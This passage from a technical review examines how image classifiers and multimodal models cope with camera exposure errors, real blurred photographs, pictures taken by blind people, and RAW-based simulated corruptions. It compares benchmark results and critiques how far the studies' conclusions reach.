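Auto exposure now beat the manual average for every network, whereas with the television it did worse than that average for most of them. The manual average depends heavily on how many of the 27 settings suit the brightness of the scene, so it is a poor standard for judging auto exposure.

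The hardened ResNet-50 also moved up the ranking. With auto exposure, it beat EfficientNet-B3 (33.6%) and SwinV2-B (30.8%), both of which had beaten it on the television pictures. Some property of the printed photographs seems to favor hardened networks, and a later study offers a likely explanation.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, rebuilt the experiment with 20 of the pictures, a Sony camera, five light levels and the same manual settings. The 2025 paper doesn't fully explain how large each picture was on its sheet, but most of the released crops are only about 300 pixels wide, which suggests a small print. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared small prints, typically about 2 centimetres wide, with prints 13 centimetres wide. They photographed both sizes with and without zooming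 in. These are the accuracies of the two ResNet-50s in per cent:

| Photographs | Plain, auto | Hardened, auto | Plain, manual average | Hardened, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 11.7 | 26.0 | 10.2 | 21.0 |
| Small print | 20.0 | 64.3 | 14.8 | 33.1 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0 | 61.0 | 16.6 | 40.3 |
| Large print | 70.0 | 71.0 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3 | 71.7 | 41.0 | 49.5 |

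With auto exposure, the hardened network led by 44 points on the small prints and by 1 point on the large ones. Much of its advantage on ImageNet-ES Diverse may therefore come from handling lost detail and printing artefacts rather than wrong camera settings.

Hardening looks more effective against wrong settings in the manual columns. The large prints preserve detail well, and most of the 27 settings expose them badly, yet the hardened network still led by more than 8 points, compared with 11 on the television pictures. These figures are rough because each of the 20 pictures counts for 5 points.

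Yuan and colleagues also photographed four solid objects, scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars, under three kinds of lighting. The hardened network scored 42.9% across 288 manual settings and the plain one scored 26.7%. With auto exposure they scored 66.7% and 50.0%, or 8 and 6 of the 12 combinations of object and light. These results agree with the others, but four objects are too few to support a conclusion.

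### Choosing settings to suit the network

If the right settings make such a difference, a camera could look for them instead of relying on a hardened network. Lens, the method that Baek and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper, photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the photograph about which the network is most confident. With $P_M(c \mid x_p)$ for the probability that network $M$ gives to class $c$ when it sees the photograph taken at setting $p$, the chosen setting is

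$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \max_{c}\; P_M(c \mid x_p).$$

Lens needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged. On ImageNet-ES, it raised the plain ResNet-50 from 32.1% with auto exposure to 78.6%, and the hardened one from 53.2% to 83.1%, so the hardened network's lead shrank from 21 points to less than 5. On the printed pictures, Lens raised the plain network to 43.3% and the hardened one to 65.1%, and the lead grew slightly, from about 19 points to 22. If the lead there comes largely from small prints, that would explain why better settings didn't shrink it, since no exposure setting can restore detail that the print has lost.

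Baek and colleagues calculate that choosing the best photograph of each picture would raise the plain ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-ES still further, to 92.4%, above its 86.0% on the originals. This ceiling is too generous, because it gives the network 27 attempts at each picture and uses the correct label to pick among them. A real system could choose only by the network's confidence, which is sometimes high when the answer is wrong.

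Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds per scene. Limiting the search to 6 cuts this to about half a second. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, the shorter search lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on the television pictures but by 7 or 8 on the printed ones.

Yuan and colleagues found no average benefit from Lens in any of their own set-ups. For example, 12 networks averaged 86.3% with auto exposure and 85.1% with Lens on the large prints, and 62.5% with auto exposure and 51.4% with Lens on the solid objects. On the same 20 pictures in the original dataset, Lens had scored 49.0% and auto exposure 28.4%. Both ResNet-50s, however, still did better with Lens on the large prints.

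So auto exposure's poor results on the printed dataset were apparently specific to that set-up. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the Canon camera set its exposure for the white sheet, which left the small picture on it too dark. But their own small prints also sat on white pages, and auto exposure was still competitive there, so the white sheet can't be the whole explanation. Print quality, lighting and the two cameras' software may all have contributed, and the uncropped originals that could help separate these factors are not public.

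In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can make up for the wrong exposure afterwards. They used CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, which scored 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on ImageNet-ES with auto exposure and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. They then ran seven methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions to each test picture, with and without extra copies of the picture in altered brightness, hue and saturation. Brightening a copy can't restore a highlight that the sensor clipped, and the altered copies lowered every method's score on ImageNet-ES by 0.3 to 8 points. They made hardly any difference on the printed pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse.

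Using several photographs of the same picture can improve accuracy. Im and colleagues take all 27 photographs, keep the five whose early-layer features are closest to those of ImageNet images, and take a vote among the predictions for cropped and flipped copies of those five. This gave 87.9% accuracy on ImageNet-ES, which uses pictures shown on a television, and 67.3% on the printed pictures. Five photographs chosen at random gave 86.5% and 61.9%, so most of the gain on the television pictures came from having several exposures. The method also uses a version of CLIP with specially trained prompts, which scored 89.0% on the original images, so 87.9% is not the full recovery it appears to be when compared with standard CLIP's clean score.

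These later studies provide little evidence about the newest networks. Yuan and colleagues used the same 12 networks as the 2025 paper, and CLIP dates from 2021. It is still unknown how well current multimodal models perform when the exposure is wrong.

### Settings that few photographers would choose

Both ImageNet-ES datasets give every manual setting the same weight, and many of the settings are unusual. For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) collected 356,459 Flickr photographs together with their camera settings. The ISO values in their analysis run from 50 to 3,200, while a third of the manual test photographs in ImageNet-ES use 16,000. With the lamps on, the plain ResNet-50 was right 79.0% of the time at its best settings and 4.5% at its worst. Its average accuracy depends strongly on how many very poor settings the designers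 included, so a score of 50% is a poor guide to how often the network would fail in ordinary use.

Auto exposure is closer to how most people take pictures, but scores measured with it depend on how the particular camera measures light when photographing a small bright picture in a dark room or a small print on a white sheet. A network can also react to camera settings that don't visibly degrade the image. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each Flickr photograph and could still predict settings such as ISO from the network's internal features better than by chance.

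Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a photographed display doesn't reproduce how light falls on solid objects. A lamp to the left of a real dog puts its right side in shadow, but the same lamp would brighten a print of the dog fairly evenly and leave the shadows where they were in the original photograph. Re-photographing also adds faults. Even at the best manual setting, the plain ResNet-50 scored 6 points lower on the photographs of the television than on the original files.

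The lack of movement in these experiments probably matters most for choosing settings. When nothing moves, a shutter time of a quarter of a second collects more light without blurring the picture, but with a handheld camera or a running dog in the scene, the blur would usually ruin it. Lens also needs the scene to stay still while it takes its photographs. *ADEPT* (2026) addresses this for networks that estimate distance from a single picture. It predicts how risky the current photograph is for the network and uses its recent predictions to choose the next exposure and gain as the camera, the scene and the light change.

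## Do hardened classifiers hold up on the flawed photographs people take?

Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether hardening classifiers against simulated corruptions helps with the flaws in everyday photographs. These flaws are uncontrolled, unlike those in the ImageNet-ES experiments, where researchers photographed the same pictures at every camera setting.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to simulated changes carries over to real ones weakly or not at all. However, their real test sets contained things like household objects in odd positions, not pictures chosen for being blurred or noisy. They also left open the possibility that robustness to one particular corruption predicts robustness to one particular real change, even if average robustness over many corruptions does not.

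Hendrycks and colleagues replied with a more direct test, which compares a simulated fault with the real version of the same fault.

### A thousand blurry photographs

Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, selected from Flickr searches that paired class names with the word "blurry". The table gives error rates, in per cent, for a plain ResNet-50, eight modified versions of it and the larger ResNet-152. The simulated-blur figure is the average across ImageNet-C's four blurs.

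| Network | Clean | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Trained against perturbations designed to fool it | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Speckle noise in training | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Painted textures in training | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| Added attention modules | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
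| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

These results are good evidence that simulated blur ranks the networks in nearly the same order as real blur. Every change that reduced errors on simulated blur also reduced them on real blur, and the one change that increased errors did so on both. The rank correlation between the simulated-blur and real-blur results is about 0.94. Clean accuracy can't explain this match, because its rank correlation with the real-blur results is only about 0.47. For example, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is slightly worse than the plain one on clean pictures but the best on real blur.

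DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, so about a third of the improvement carried over. With 1,000 pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The 7-point gain is too large to be chance, but the four networks scoring between 54.2% and 54.8% are too close to rank.

Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their results on this set and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Blur accounts for only four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, and nothing here tests the noise, weather or compression. The search also favours obvious or deliberate blur over the slight softness of an ordinary bad snapshot, because someone had to notice the blur, mention it and still think the photograph worth uploading. Nobody recorded whether the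 blur came from focus, a shaking hand or a moving subject, so we can't tell from these photographs which of the four simulated blurs is the best stand-in.

In a second test of real cameras in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of shop in Google StreetView pictures from a new camera system, then tested them on pictures from an older one. The plain ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. With AugMix it rose from 26.6% to 28.0%, and with DeepAugment from 30.5% to 31.2%. The older camera's pictures were only slightly harder to classify, so hardening had little room to help.

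### Photographs by blind people

A person who can't see the screen often can't tell that a photograph is blurred, tilted or missing half of the object. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, built VizWiz-Classification from 8,900 such pictures, which blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Crowdworkers labelled the pictures with 200 ImageNet categories. About a third have more than one label, and a classifier is right if it names any of them.

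Earlier crowdworkers had already marked the flaws in 7,147 of the pictures, five people to a picture. Bafghi and Gurari count a flaw as present if at least two of the five reported it:

| Flaw | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Bad framing | 3,755 |
| Blur | 2,528 |
| Rotation | 1,112 |
| Too bright | 320 |
| Too dark | 287 |
| Object obscured | 169 |

The categories do not include noise or JPEG compression, so a grainy photograph of a dim room would be labelled only "too dark". ImageNet-C, in turn, has nothing like a sideways object, a thumb over the lens, or bad framing, which affects 72% of the flawed pictures.

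Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 networks, and all of them did worse on the 5,193 flawed pictures than on the 3,949 "clean" ones, by 6.7 to 12.8 percentage points (10.3 on average). The true difference is probably larger, because the two groups overlap. A picture counts as clean if two of the five people saw no flaw, even if two others saw one. Only 7,147 pictures have these labels, so at least 1,995 of them, about half of the clean ones, must be in both groups.

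Hardening did not help much, according to the scores that Bafghi and Gurari list for each network. All figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | VizWiz, flawed | VizWiz, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.6 | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| With AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 35.9 | 46.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 34.9 | 46.0 |
| With both | 75.8 | 56.7 | 34.1 | 44.5 |
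| Anti-aliased ResNet-50 (average of three) | 76.9 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 45.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 47.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment | 84.3 | 54.7 | 39.1 | 49.9 |
| The same with AdvProp | 85.1 | 62.0 | 44.7 | 53.2 |

Training ResNet-50 with both DeepAugment and AugMix raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C by 17 points, but the resulting network scored 3 points lower than the plain ResNet-50 on the flawed photographs.

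The plain ResNet-50 is a suspiciously strong baseline, though, matching EfficientNet-B5 on the flawed pictures despite being 7 points less accurate on ImageNet. The plain ResNet-101 is also about 5 points better on them than its anti-aliased versions, which smooth the network's internal signals and are slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Bafghi and Gurari drew on two software collections, so the plain networks may have come with different weights or image preprocessing from the hardened ones. The anti-aliased ResNet-50s are perhaps a safer comparison, and the network with both treatments performs about as well as they do on both flawed and clean pictures. Hardening may therefore have done no harm, but a very large gain on ImageNet-C brought no visible gain on the flawed pictures.

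The 14 ResNet-50s trained directly on particular image changes, such as JPEG compression, fog or motion blur, all scored at least 3.5 points below the plain network too. Most also lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Bafghi and Gurari conclude that robustness treatments provide no robustness on their dataset. That holds for the 60 treated networks on average, but AdvProp is an exception. It also trains the network on pictures slightly altered to fool it, and processes them with separate normalisation settings so that they don't disturb what the network learns from clean pictures. Bafghi and Gurari list EfficientNets of eight sizes with and without AdvProp. At every size, AdvProp raised accuracy by 3.4 to 6.9 points on flawed pictures and by less on clean ones. It also raised the ImageNet-C scores. Some hardening therefore does carry over to these photographs.

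They suggest that the other treatments fail because their designers tailored them to ImageNet-C. This explanation fits the networks trained on its corruptions, but AugMix and DeepAugment deliberately avoid them. A simpler explanation is that most of the flawed pictures are badly framed, and neither method was designed to help when half of an object is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen something similar in photographs of clothes. When much of a garment was covered by other things, a plain ResNet-50 scored 41.2 in mean average precision, and AugMix and DeepAugment each raised this only to 42.8.

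The results therefore don't contradict Real Blurry Images. That would require comparing the hardened and plain ResNet-50 on the 2,528 blurred pictures alone, but Bafghi and Gurari list scores for separate flaws only for their five best networks, none of which is a ResNet-50.

### How well does ImageNet-C predict these scores?

Bafghi and Gurari also plotted accuracy on ImageNet-C against accuracy on their own photographs for 90 of the networks and fitted straight lines. Across all flawed photographs, the slope is 0.56, so a network that is 10 points better on ImageNet-C tends to be 5.6 points better on the photographs. The slope is 0.42 for blur alone and 0.69 for brightness.

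They take this as a sign that ImageNet-C underestimates real flaws. The slopes do show that classifiers improve less on these photographs than on the benchmark. But the two rankings could still match perfectly, since all the points could lie exactly on a rising line with a slope below 1.

Networks' error rates on simulated corruptions are a poor match for their error rates on real photographs. Networks scored on average 32 points lower on photographs that were too bright than on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, and 12 points lower on blurred photographs than on simulated blur, though some did slightly better on the real blur. The blurred photographs also show harder subjects, and heavier blur alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores because ImageNet-C's blurs are already strong.

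The list of scores allows a rough check of whether ImageNet-C predicts how classifiers rank on flawed photographs better than accuracy on ordinary, clean ImageNet does. For the list's 28 versions of ResNet-50, which share a basic design and differ mainly in training, it does not. The rank correlation with accuracy on flawed photographs is 0.85 for ImageNet-C and 0.91 for ordinary ImageNet, or 0.91 and 0.92 without the doubtful plain network. Both correlations are high largely because the list includes some very weak networks that do badly on everything.

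This is the opposite of the result for Real Blurry Images, where simulated blur predicted the networks' order and clean accuracy did not. The two comparisons used different sets of networks, but the photographs also had different faults. Simulated blur may be a useful test for blurred photographs but a poor one for a collection in which most of the faults are in framing.

### What else changes with the flaw

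The 10.3-point gap between clean and flawed pictures does not isolate the effect of the flaws, because nobody took a good photograph of the same object for comparison. People may take more bad photographs of things that are hard to recognise anyway, such as shiny packets or small bottles.

The subjects of the photographs seem to matter a great deal. Average accuracy is 41.9 points lower on the flawed pictures in VizWiz-Classification than on ImageNet, and 31.6 points lower on the clean ones. Even allowing for flawed pictures mislabelled as clean, most of the loss seems to come from something other than the flaws that crowdworkers marked. Networks trained on much more data than ImageNet had an effective robustness of 3.7 points when Bafghi and Gurari predicted their scores from ImageNet, but only 0.1 when they predicted the scores on flawed pictures from those on clean VizWiz pictures. The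 extra data apparently helped the networks recognise household objects in phone pictures, with or without flaws.

Oddly, the scores for separate flaws imply that VOLO, the best of the 100 networks, did better on pictures with more flaws. It was right on 56.9% of the blurred pictures and 54.7% of the badly framed ones, but on only 51.8% of all flawed pictures. Its average score across the six flaws, weighted by the number of pictures with each flaw, is 54.4%. That average counts a picture with two flaws twice, so it can exceed 51.8% only if VOLO was right more often on pictures with more flaws. Three of the other four best networks show the same pattern just as clearly. A second flaw is unlikely to make an object easier to recognise, so perhaps many of the pictures with several flaws show large, familiar objects held too close to the lens, which would make them blurred and badly framed but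 still easy to recognise.

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tried to separate the flaws statistically. They had 25 versions of CLIP choose a name for each picture from a list. On average, CLIP was 15 points less accurate on pictures taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

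To estimate what each flaw contributes, they fitted a logistic regression. In its simplest form, it models the probability $p$ that CLIP is right about a picture as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the picture has flaw $k$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_k$ then reflects the effect of that flaw with the other recorded flaws held constant, and Massiceti and colleagues convert it into an average change in $p$. They did this for VizWiz-Classification and for ORBIT, a set of phone videos in which 67 blind or low-vision people filmed 486 of their own objects. The table sets their estimates, averaged over the 25 versions, beside the plain differences that Bafghi and Gurari measured. All values are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

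| Flaw | VizWiz, plain difference (100 ImageNet networks) | VizWiz, separate effect (CLIP) | ORBIT, separate effect (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | −7.5 | −1 | +4 |
| Blur | −6.0 | −1 | −11 |
| Rotation | −14.6 | −8 | −9 |
| Too bright | −11.1 | −3 | −23 for both lighting faults |
| Too dark | −5.3 | −5 | (as above) |
| Object obscured | −17.5 | −14 | −9 |

(Massiceti and colleagues give 8 points for lighting in VizWiz, which appears to be the sum of the effects for too bright and too dark.)

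In VizWiz, the separate effects of framing and blur are close to zero. This may be partly because blurred pictures often have other flaws, so the plain difference for blur also includes the effects of those flaws. But CLIP was also trained on far more varied pictures than most of the ImageNet networks and chose from a different list of names, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

In ORBIT, blur lowered scores by 11 points. The flaw has the same name in both datasets, but a frame from a moving video may be much more blurred than a still photograph that two of five people called blurry. Frames from the same video also resemble each other, so ORBIT's 93,698 frames provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated photographs would.

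The estimated gain of 4 points from bad framing reflects how the ORBIT videos were filmed. The people filming had instructions to start with the phone close to the object and then move it away. The early frames cut off part of the object but show it large, which makes it easier to recognise. The regression had no variable for distance, so the benefit of being close appeared as a benefit of bad framing. The other estimates could contain similar errors that are harder to spot. In VizWiz, for example, the regression accounts for the flaws but not for what the object is.

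### Current multimodal models

People who want to know what is in a photograph now mostly ask a multimodal model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words. Tests of these models still rely heavily on simulated faults. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C approach to multimodal models. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to reason about degradations, using 11,000 examples whose "realistic" faults are synthesised.

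Some simulated faults barely affect such models. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an unmodified model correctly answered between 55% and 61% of questions about everyday scenes under blur, noise, JPEG compression, overexposure and underexposure, each at three severities. Its score was 57.6% under the mildest JPEG compression and 58.1% under the strongest, and it rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure got worse.

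Real photographs by blind people caused far larger losses. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on 1,859 photographs of packaged products such as soup, cereal and skin cream. They identified each product by hand, with its brand and variety where possible, because a fluent description of the wrong product can score well on the usual automatic metrics.

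They separated good and bad photographs more strictly than VizWiz-Classification does. The 729 good ones had no visible flaws, even mild ones, while at least four of five crowdworkers had reported a flaw in each of the 1,130 bad ones. The best model identified 98% of the products in the good photographs. GPT-4.1 did best on the bad ones, identifying 75% of the products overall and 69% when a photograph had several flaws.

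The contrast with the simulated results is partly due to the task. A blurred street scene still shows whether a car is parked next to a tree, but slight blur can make "low sodium" unreadable. The faults also differ, since the simulated set has no rotation or bad framing.

The good and bad photographs also show different products, so the 23-point difference has the same weakness as the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues found that content itself affected performance. The models did worse on panels of nutritional information and on cans, which are harder to frame than boxes and have labels that curve out of sight.

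Lost information can't explain most of the errors, though. The researchers kept a photograph only if they could identify the product, sometimes by comparing it with pictures online, so enough of the label or packaging had usually survived for a person to recognise it. This selection also makes the test easier than real use, where nobody can identify the product in some photographs. However, much stronger models have since replaced all four, and the best ones available in late 2026 would probably score above 75%.

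## Does more realistic simulation give better tests or better models?

Several groups have tried to make simulated faults more like those of real cameras while keeping the main advantage of simulation, which is having an undamaged version of every picture.

More realistic simulation might produce tests that predict performance on captured degradations better than ImageNet-C does, and training pictures that make a model more accurate on those degradations. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Training pictures only need to include noise like the camera's somewhere in their range, but a test also needs the right amount of it, or it may rank the wrong model first.

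### Running the camera backwards

Most photographs exist only as finished files. To add a sensor fault to one, a program can estimate the RAW image behind it:

1. Undo the tone curve, so that pixel values are again proportional to light.
2. Undo the colour correction and divide each channel by its white-balance factor.
3. Add the fault, for example by reducing the light and adding shot and read noise.
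4. Repeat the camera's processing to get a finished picture.

With $y$ for the finished picture, $d$ for the fault and $\hat{P}$ for an approximation of the camera's processing,

$$\text{simulated} = \hat{P}\left(d\left(\hat{P}^{-1}(y)\right)\right).$$

*Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) uses this method to turn normally lit drone pictures into dark ones.

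*Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) points out that the inversion is never exact, because processing discards information. Guessing the wrong tone curve does less harm than one might expect. Suppose the camera's own curve turned a light level of 0.4 into a pixel value of 0.73, which the usual curve decodes as 0.5. Without a fault, step 4 would return the pixel to 0.73, cancelling the error. But the program would add shot noise for a light level of 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the noise's standard deviation would be about 12% too large.

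*Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) tested this kind of training on real dark pictures, in which the network had to find each object and trace its outline. The researchers used a Canon camera on a tripod to take 2,230 pairs of pictures, one at normal exposure and one 10 to 100 times shorter. They trained the same network on different versions of the training pictures and tested it on 669 real dark RAW images.

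| Training pictures | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Bright finished pictures | 31.6 |
| The same, converted back to approximate RAW | 33.8 |
| The same, with noise but no conversion | 35.1 |
| The same, with conversion and noise | 38.0 |
| Real dark RAW images | 39.0 |

The full simulation closed more than four fifths of the gap between training on bright pictures and training on real dark ones. The test pictures were RAW images, so the conversion also put the training pictures into the test format. Some of the 2.9-point gain over adding noise alone may come from this match rather than from more realistic noise. The bright pictures also came from the same camera as the test set. With COCO's everyday photographs as the starting point, the full simulation reached only 29.4%, up from 23.2% without it.

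These results are consistent with RSBlur and Rawgment, where more realistic synthesis brought gains. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), which trains a network to brighten dark pictures, also supports adding noise in RAW rather than to the finished picture.

All of this concerns training. Finding out whether inverted pictures make a good test would require running several networks on both simulated and real dark pictures and comparing the rankings. The Canon dataset uses real pictures partly out of concern that results on synthetic ones can differ severely from real performance.

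### Changing the processing of real RAW files

Real RAW files don't need inversion. Oala and colleagues trained networks to classify white blood cells in RAW microscope images and to mark cars in RAW drone images. They processed each image in 12 ways, using every combination of three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods. They trained a separate network on each of the 12 versions and tested it on all 12.

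They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3, leaving out those that an ISP couldn't plausibly cause, such as snow and motion blur.

| Task | Same processing as in training (%) | Average over processing variants (%) | Average over corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, accuracy | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Cars, intersection over union | 71 | 65 | 49 |

A new demosaicing method is a much milder change than severity 3 noise, so the difference in losses is expected. The networks also ranked differently under the two kinds of test. For blood cells, none of the three best networks under changed processing was among the three best under corruptions. For cars, one network was in the top three under both. Oala and colleagues conclude that unrealistic corruptions can lead people to choose the wrong model.

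That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If the two rankings of 12 networks were unrelated, their top threes would share no networks 38% of the time and exactly one 49% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with unrelated rankings, but the networks had the same design and differed only in how their training pictures were processed, so there may have been little difference in performance to rank. The experiment also has no pictures from a second microscope or drone camera to check which ranking is right. The argument for the processing variants is physical, because each of their test pictures could have come from some camera's software, which isn't true of every picture in ImageNet-C.

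A software ISP can also search for its own worst settings. Let $V$ be the normally processed pictures, $\tilde{V}$ the same pictures under changed settings $\tilde{\theta}$, $Y$ the correct labels and $\mathcal{L}$ the network's error. The search solves

$$\min_{\tilde{\theta}}\; \lambda \lVert V - \tilde{V} \rVert_2^2 - \mathcal{L}(\tilde{V}, Y),$$

so it looks for settings that cause many errors while changing the picture little, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the change smaller. The blood-cell network was most sensitive to denoising and to the black level, the small offset that a camera subtracts from every RAW value. In one comparison, changes to a blur setting altered the pictures almost twice as much as changes to the black level but cost about a third less accuracy. This could help a laboratory decide which microscope settings to keep fixed.

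### Corrupting RAW files

RAW-Bench, the benchmark in *RAW-Adapter*, adds 17 corruptions to real RAW images taken in fairly normal conditions. The detection set has 4,259 street pictures from a Nikon camera, and the segmentation set has 1,153 pictures from an iPhone. The scores below are for networks trained on uncorrupted RAW images, measured by mean average precision for detection and mIoU for segmentation.

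| Corruption | How the program makes it | Detection (%) | Segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.7 | 57.6 |
| Low light | 5% to 40% of the light, plus sensor noise | 74.9 | 29.7 |
| Overexposure | 3.5 to 5 times the light | 80.5 | 54.9 |
| Flare | Adds one of 10 flare patterns | 44.4 | 22.0 |
| Low light and flare | Both of the above | 17.5 | 6.1 |
| Fog | Scattering model with estimated depth | 54.7 | 29.7 |
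| Rain | Adds streaks | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| Rain and fog | Both of the above | 52.8 | 7.8 |
| Snow | Covers parts of the picture with flakes | 36.3 | 15.5 |
| Motion blur | Blur pattern from a software library | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | Blur pattern from a software library | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| Sensor noise | Shot, read and rounding noise | 82.9 | 32.4 |
| Sensor damage | Black lines and white dots | 80.6 | 34.4 |
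| Vignetting | Darkens the edges | 87.5 | 56.2 |
| Moiré | Blends in a pattern of stripes | 80.1 | 37.8 |
| Chromatic aberration | Distorts red, green and blue differently | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| iPhone X colours | Network imitates the other sensor | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| Samsung S9 colours | Network imitates the other sensor | 87.5 | 48.8 |

Working in RAW makes the noise and exposure faults more realistic, but it does little for rain and snow. A general image-altering library adds the streaks and flakes, and the streets in the pictures still look dry and sunlit. The low-light formula also treats the original picture as noise-free, a simplification that Yoshimura and colleagues found harmful for mild darkening. These networks read the RAW image directly, so the faults never pass through an ordinary ISP.

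*RAW-Adapter* also tests detectors on LOD, a set of real low-light RAW pictures, which allows a rough check of whether the simulation ranks methods correctly. The table compares six ways of preparing a RAW image for the same type of detector, trained separately for each test on the kind of picture used in that test. Scores are mean average precision in per cent.

| Preparation of the RAW image | Simulated low light | Real low light |
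|---|---|---|
| RAW-Adapter | 86.6 | 62.1 |
| Hand-designed software ISP | 84.6 | 54.4 |
| Reconfig-ISP | 83.8 | 61.2 |
| Dirty-Pixel | 83.6 | 61.6 |
| Demosaicing only | 82.6 | 58.5 |
| InvISP | 74.7 | 56.9 |

The rank correlation is only 0.37, because the hand-designed ISP ranked second in simulated darkness and last in real darkness. The other five methods ranked in almost the same order in both. Six methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two sets use different cameras and show different objects, so the hand-designed ISP's drop in rank may not be due to the darkness.

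The evidence on training is also thin. Random changes to brightness, colour, noise and blur in the RAW training images raised scores by 2.4 to 9.0 points in simulated low light and by 0 to 0.7 points on LOD. But the LOD detectors had already trained on 1,800 real low-light pictures, so they had less to gain.

Other work in RAW relies even more on simulated tests. In *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration*, Conde, Vasluianu and Timofte (2024) trained networks to repair RAW phone pictures with simulated noise, blur and exposure faults. Their own network raised PSNR from 35.4 to 38.9 dB on test pictures degraded by the same simulation. They also show a repaired real capture, but give no score for it.

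### Adding distance

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* simulates corruptions using the distance of each part of a scene from the camera. For defocus, the program splits the image into layers by distance, blurs each according to how far it lies from the plane of focus, and recombines them. For motion blur, it converts the image into a 3D point cloud and moves a virtual camera through it. A network fills in the gaps that open up behind nearby objects, and the program combines the views. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so another network estimates them.

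The researchers checked the realism of their defocus against Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, because labelled real pictures were scarce. They made 200 pictures with each method and measured the errors of a network that predicts which way each surface faces. Across pictures, the errors under the two methods had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. This shows that their simulation agrees with one that needs more computation, but not that either matches real photographs.

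On ImageNet, the depth-based corruptions rank classifiers broadly as ImageNet-C does, with some differences. For example, combining DeepAugment with AugMix helped much less on them than on ImageNet-C. This combination also helped less on real blurry photographs than on simulated blur. The depth-based test may therefore be closer to reality in this respect, but the researchers did not compare it with such photographs.

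Training the network on depth-based corruptions as well as ImageNet-C's lowered its error on the After Effects pictures from 6.5 to 4.9. On OASIS, a set of ordinary photographs without added corruptions, its error rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.7 degrees. For other real photographs and videos, the paper shows sharper-looking predictions but gives no scores.

In tests by Loiseau and colleagues, depth-based fog predicted scores in real fog somewhat better than ImageNet-C's fog or clean pictures did, though the differences could be due to chance.

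### Breaking the camera

The 16 camera failures in Becker and colleagues' COCO-Degradation benchmark imitate broken equipment rather than bad conditions. They include damaged sensors and focus motors, faulty ISP steps, and circuit-board faults that corrupt the image in memory or in transit.

A small fault early in the processing can have a large effect. Suppose the camera fails to subtract the black level and leaves an offset of 0.02 in every RAW value. The tone curve turns this into 0.17, so black areas become dark grey. If white balance doubles the red channel before the tone curve, red comes out at 0.23 and the shadows look reddish. ImageNet-C's brightness and contrast corruptions don't produce this combination of lighter blacks and a red tint.

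The argument for these tests is again physical, since real components can fail and a car maker needs to know what happens when they do. But Becker and colleagues compared families of simulated faults with each other, so their comparison can't show whether the simulated failures predict performance with a broken camera. It also matters how often such faults occur. If one sensor in a million fails this way, a detector's score on a damaged sensor is a poor guide to its everyday accuracy.

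### Learning the fault from examples

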